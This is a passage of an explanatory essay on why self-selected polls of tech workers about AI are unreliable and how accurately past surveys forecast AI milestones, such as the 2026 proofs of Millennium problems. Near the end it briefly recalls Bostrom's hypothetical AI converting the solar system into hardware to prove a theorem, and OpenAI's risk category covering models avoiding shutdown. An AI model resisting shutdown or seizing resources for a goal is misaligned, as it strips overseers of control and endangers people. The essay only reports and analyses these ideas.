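The first time people took part, they stated their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into every combination of these eight traits, which made 176,256 cells. With about two participants per cell on average, many cells were nearly or completely empty. The team therefore fitted a statistical model that estimated each cell's support for Obama partly from similar cells. It then averaged the cells according to their size in the electorate:

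estimate = Σ (size of cell × estimated support in cell) / Σ (size of cell)

The cell sizes came from exit-poll interviews with 101,638 voters in 2008. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share differed from the result by 0.6 points.

So a very unrepresentative poll can produce an accurate figure, but the Xbox team knew eight relevant facts about every participant, including two that predict a person's vote very well: party and previous vote. It also knew how common each combination of those facts was among voters. Someone who runs a poll on X has neither kind of information. Because X hides who voted, she can't separate researchers from engineers, let alone people who already worried about AI from people who had never thought about it. Even if she knew everything about her respondents, she would have no equivalent of an exit poll from which to learn how many tech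 workers of each kind there are.

Weighting by the wrong traits leaves much of the error. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

Weighting can also increase the error. In Meng's version of the formula for weighted data, the middle term becomes √((1 − f + C²)/f), where C is the standard deviation of the voters' weights divided by their average. If C is 1 and f is small, this term grows by about 41%, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than about 29%.

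Combining many informal polls doesn't avoid these problems. Cerina and Duch warn in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that simply adding up social-media samples usually gives severely biased estimates.

### What professional pollsters have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, once considered it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, as Langer (2026) recalled. Since 2015, it has allowed pollsters to give a measure of precision for such samples if they explain the statistical model behind it. AAPOR (2016) offers sample wording, which always includes the assumption that the weighted estimates are roughly unbiased and whether anyone has checked this. AAPOR notes that such checks are quite rare.

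AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended that June, sets out the current rules. A pollster who has no model for estimating the poll's precision must state that the sample was not random, that no measure of precision is available, and how this may affect the conclusions. The code also limits claims about a wider population to what the sampling method justifies. Along with the result, pollsters must publish the exact question, the sponsor, the dates, the recruitment method, the number of answers and any steps taken against bots and repeat voting. If they didn't weight the data, they must say so.

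People who post polls on X are mostly not members of AAPOR, but they could follow these rules in a few lines. For the imaginary poll, the note might read:

> Between 1 and 8 December 2026, 5,000 accounts voted after seeing a post on my account. Anyone could vote, and I did not check who the voters were or where they worked. The results are unweighted. This was not a random sample, so I give no margin of error, and the percentages describe only the people who voted.

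ABC News does not consider fully self-selected samples valid or reliable enough for its reporting. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA) warns journalists about pollsters who defend poor polls by calling them "representative".

### What an informal poll can be used for

A self-selected poll accurately counts the answers of its own voters. If the population is "everyone who voted in this poll", then f is 1 and the error in Meng's formula is zero. Such a poll is useful to someone who wants to know about only those voters, such as a writer deciding which of her readers' beliefs to discuss next.

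A self-selected poll can also show that a view exists. In the example, about 3,200 votes supported the view. If each came from a different, real tech worker, at least 0.3% of the million hold it. That would refute the claim that nobody in technology holds the view, but it is very weak evidence of how common the view is.

The comments on a self-selected poll are often more useful than the percentages, because they can help a researcher design a proper survey even if the voters aren't typical. Blind's users gave reasons for siding with Musk or Zuckerberg, and Slashdot's readers noticed that the answers to their poll overlapped. A researcher can turn such reasons into answer options, and find out which words people misunderstand, before paying for the survey.

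Repeating a poll on the same account to measure change is a more doubtful use. An error of 14 points would cancel out when the author compares the two polls only if both had the same error. AAPOR (2022) advises anyone measuring change to keep the wording and method as similar as possible, but the author can't control who votes, even if she repeats her question word for word.

Suppose that 5,000 tech workers vote in each of two polls, and that half of all tech workers hold the opinion both times. Those who hold it are 1.8 times as likely to vote as the others in the first poll, and 2.1 times as likely in the second. The correlation between holding the opinion and voting rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and the result rises from 64% to 68%. By the usual formula, a difference of more than about 2 points between two such polls is too large to attribute to chance, so the author would report a clear shift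 in opinion even though nobody had changed their mind.

Something like this happened in the 2012 election campaign, when most polls showed large swings, especially around the first presidential debate. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues) found that campaign events had changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote. The same four researchers had reached a similar conclusion from the Xbox data (Rothschild, Goel and colleagues, 2014), where most of the movement disappeared once they adjusted for party affiliation. Gelman explains that supporters are more willing to answer when their candidate is doing well. People who worry about AI may likewise be keener to answer a poll in the week after an alarming news story, which is also when someone is most likely to repeat the poll.

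The Xbox team could detect this because it knew each participant's party and because more than 30,000 people had answered at least five times. Someone who repeats a poll on X sees only two sets of totals and can't tell whether the same people voted both times. Measuring a change of opinion would require questioning the same identifiable people again, as LEAP does.

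## How accurate earlier forecasts of AI have been

A survey of AI researchers records what they believed on a certain date, but people also use it as evidence of what will happen. Careful sampling and clear wording make the record more accurate, but they don't make the beliefs correct. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting, and they treat the predictions as only part of the evidence.

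A forecast can be tested only once its outcome is known. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still counted the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Several have been resolved since then, including one about an achievement that researchers had expected in the middle of the century.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2050

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked when an AI system could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and "solve one without more input from humans". Its examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050. None of the other 38 tasks had a later date.

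On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed the proof the next day.

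The proof came 24 years before the forecast date, but it doesn't quite fit the milestone because Alpöge contributed a good deal to it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he directed the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude".

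OpenAI's solution to another Millennium problem ten weeks earlier is a better match. The problem was whether smooth three-dimensional fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed about 10,000 agents on August 28 and had its answer within 88 hours. OpenAI credits an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

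Even here, people may have helped. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the possibility that the models used data from two mathematicians working on a similar breakthrough.

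These doubts matter less because the survey asked when a leading laboratory could do the task within a year, not when one would. A company whose agents solved a Millennium problem in under four days could probably have solved one without any guidance given a year. So AI very likely reached the milestone by September 2026.

The forecasting website Metaculus (2024) has a stricter version of the question, in which the AI must operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. In June 2026, the median date among 17 forecasters was December 2035, more than fourteen years before the ESPAI date despite the extra conditions. Journals can take years to review a long proof, so this question may stay open well after an AI has produced the proof.

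### How large the errors were

A 50% date of 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier solution. If the chance were the same every year, an even chance over 27 years would imply a chance within the first three years of

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

About one in fourteen events with a 7% chance should happen, so a single early success is only weak evidence that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

Another milestone was for AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems itself. The 2023 forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2045. Respondents who gave years in 2022 had expected almost the same wait, so the earlier survey was no better a guide. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026. That looks routine, though people may have posed many of the questions.

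A third milestone was for AI to download an open language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further to do better on some test. The forecast gave this at least an even chance by 2028. The research organisation Epoch AI reports results on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning the model GPT-2. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, though the later figure covers only five of the problems. RE-Bench also provides starting code, whereas the milestone allows only a one-sentence description of the task.

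| Task in the 2023 ESPAI | Even chance by | Closest event | Source for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Semafor |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | 706 results, October 2026 | Williams |
| Fine-tune an open language model | 2028 or earlier | RE-Bench score above human experts, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

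Two other tasks forecast for 2028 or earlier are harder to score. Someone would have to judge whether an AI-built payment website is secure, and test whether an imitation Taylor Swift song fools experienced listeners.

The table can't establish that researchers always expect AI too late, because only three years have passed since the survey. A task forecast for the 2040s may have come early, but it can't yet have come late. Any list of long-range forecasts with clear outcomes in 2026 will therefore contain only early arrivals, even if late ones eventually balance them. The two mathematics results are also closely related, since the same improvement in AI's mathematical ability probably produced both.

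Researchers had earlier revised their forecasts in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them, as had the dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. These are changes of opinion rather than outcomes, so the later respondents may be the ones who were wrong. The 2016 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but that should happen with nine out of ten forecasts made at 10%.

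Respondents also got the order of events wrong. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040 and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, years before it solved a famous mathematics problem. AI solved the mathematics problem first, 24 years earlier than they expected, and robots still don't seem able to wire a house. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the early proof doesn't bring it any closer if the last task they master is physical work.

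### Experts and superforecasters on benchmarks

Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems, can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study by the institute in which both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

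Experts in LEAP's Wave 4, surveyed in November and December 2025, also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

That was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models combined. A model that solves 15% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 by luck about 6% of the time. The experts were too cautious, but it is uncertain by how much.

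Superforecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. Williams reports that after OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came within weeks. Even Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

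LEAP's Wave 8 forecasts of METR's time horizons are harder to score. Panelists forecast the longest software task, in hours of human expert work, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours just before the survey closed, so the public's median was already too low. The other two medians were less than half an hour above that measurement, with nearly eight months of 2026 left. But panelists who answered earlier knew of a record of only 1.5 hours, which a forecast of 3.4 hours would more than double.

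The headline time horizons in METR's November 2026 report use a 50% success rate. A model can complete longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%, so those figures don't measure how inaccurate the Wave 8 forecasts were.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasters don't always underestimate progress on benchmarks. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers and gives these figures for five benchmarks related to AI research.

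| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Many respondents expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which may explain part of the Cybench error.

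This was a self-selected group, drawn mostly from the AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their opinions can't represent those of people in tech, but their forecasts can still be checked against results. Their task was easier than the ESPAI respondents' because they were forecasting only one year ahead. OpenAI's o3 model had also raised the FrontierMath score to 24% at about the time of the survey, so some of the rise they were predicting had already happened.

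Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

### Whether danger will also come early

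The early results tempt people to reason that if AI's abilities arrive ahead of schedule, dangerous autonomy will too. But those abilities are only one part of dangerous autonomy. The imaginary respondent who gave a 60% chance of the necessary capability by 2046 put the whole event at only 3%, after allowing for self-direction, serious harm and a failure of control. If the news from mathematics made her certain of the capability, her answer would become

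1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

To go higher, she would have to change her mind about something else as well.

She may have good reason to. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, partly because fast progress leaves less time to prepare. Nobody has been able to check these figures, but someone who trusts them and now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their estimate of the danger.

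In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Williams. The real proof involved nothing like Bostrom's scenario. That doesn't refute Bostrom, since his AI acted alone and had far greater powers than Claude. But the danger in his story lies in what the AI does to get the proof, and a proof by itself is evidence only of mathematical ability. Williams suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

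The AI Digest survey contains the closest thing to a scored forecast about autonomy. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated the risk from its models in four areas. One was "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to avoid being shut down and to improve itself. Respondents forecast whether each rating would rise during 2025.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Result |
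|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. For the three questions with an answer, it is

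(0.35² + 0.40² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they don't show that forecasters can predict risk ratings as well as they predict benchmark scores.

The autonomy rating is a company's judgment of what its own model might be able to do. It could rise without any system resisting its operators or hurting anyone. Nobody has yet scored a forecast that people would lose control of an AI system.

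The same respondents made larger errors about AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Serious harm from AI would also be an effect on the world, so a good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust forecasts of such harm. Because one forecast was too low and the other too high, the record so far doesn't show which way forecasts of harm are likely to be wrong.

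### What the age of a survey means for its use

Respondents could take account only of what they knew when they answered, and much of the evidence about AI is very recent.

| Survey | When people answered | Some later developments |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | ChatGPT |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | ChatGPT |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | AI scores above human experts on RE-Bench |
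| LEAP Wave 4 | November and December 2025 | The mathematical results of 2026 |
| LEAP Wave 8 | April and May 2026 | Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis |

The 2016 and 2022 editions of ESPAI are now mainly useful for the history of researchers' opinions. The 2023 edition is still valuable for its comparisons between randomly assigned questions, because the difference between answers to two wordings doesn't depend on the forecasts being right. But its date of 2047 for HLMI is what researchers thought in October 2023, and a writer who quotes it should say when the survey was done. LEAP's median year of 2050 for AGI is much more recent, but it also predates the results that surprised many forecasters.

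Subtracting a typical error from an old forecast doesn't bring it up to date. The best-known mathematics milestone came 24 years earlier than forecast, but taking 24 years off the 2047 forecast for HLMI gives 2023, when HLMI didn't exist. Sarma and colleagues recommend systematically comparing forecasts with outcomes as evidence accumulates. These comparisons might eventually show how large a correction each kind of forecast needs.

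The ESPAI answers about extinction hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so they may be less out of date than the forecast dates. But the researchers gave those answers before AI could solve a Millennium problem, and only asking them again would show whether that has changed their minds.
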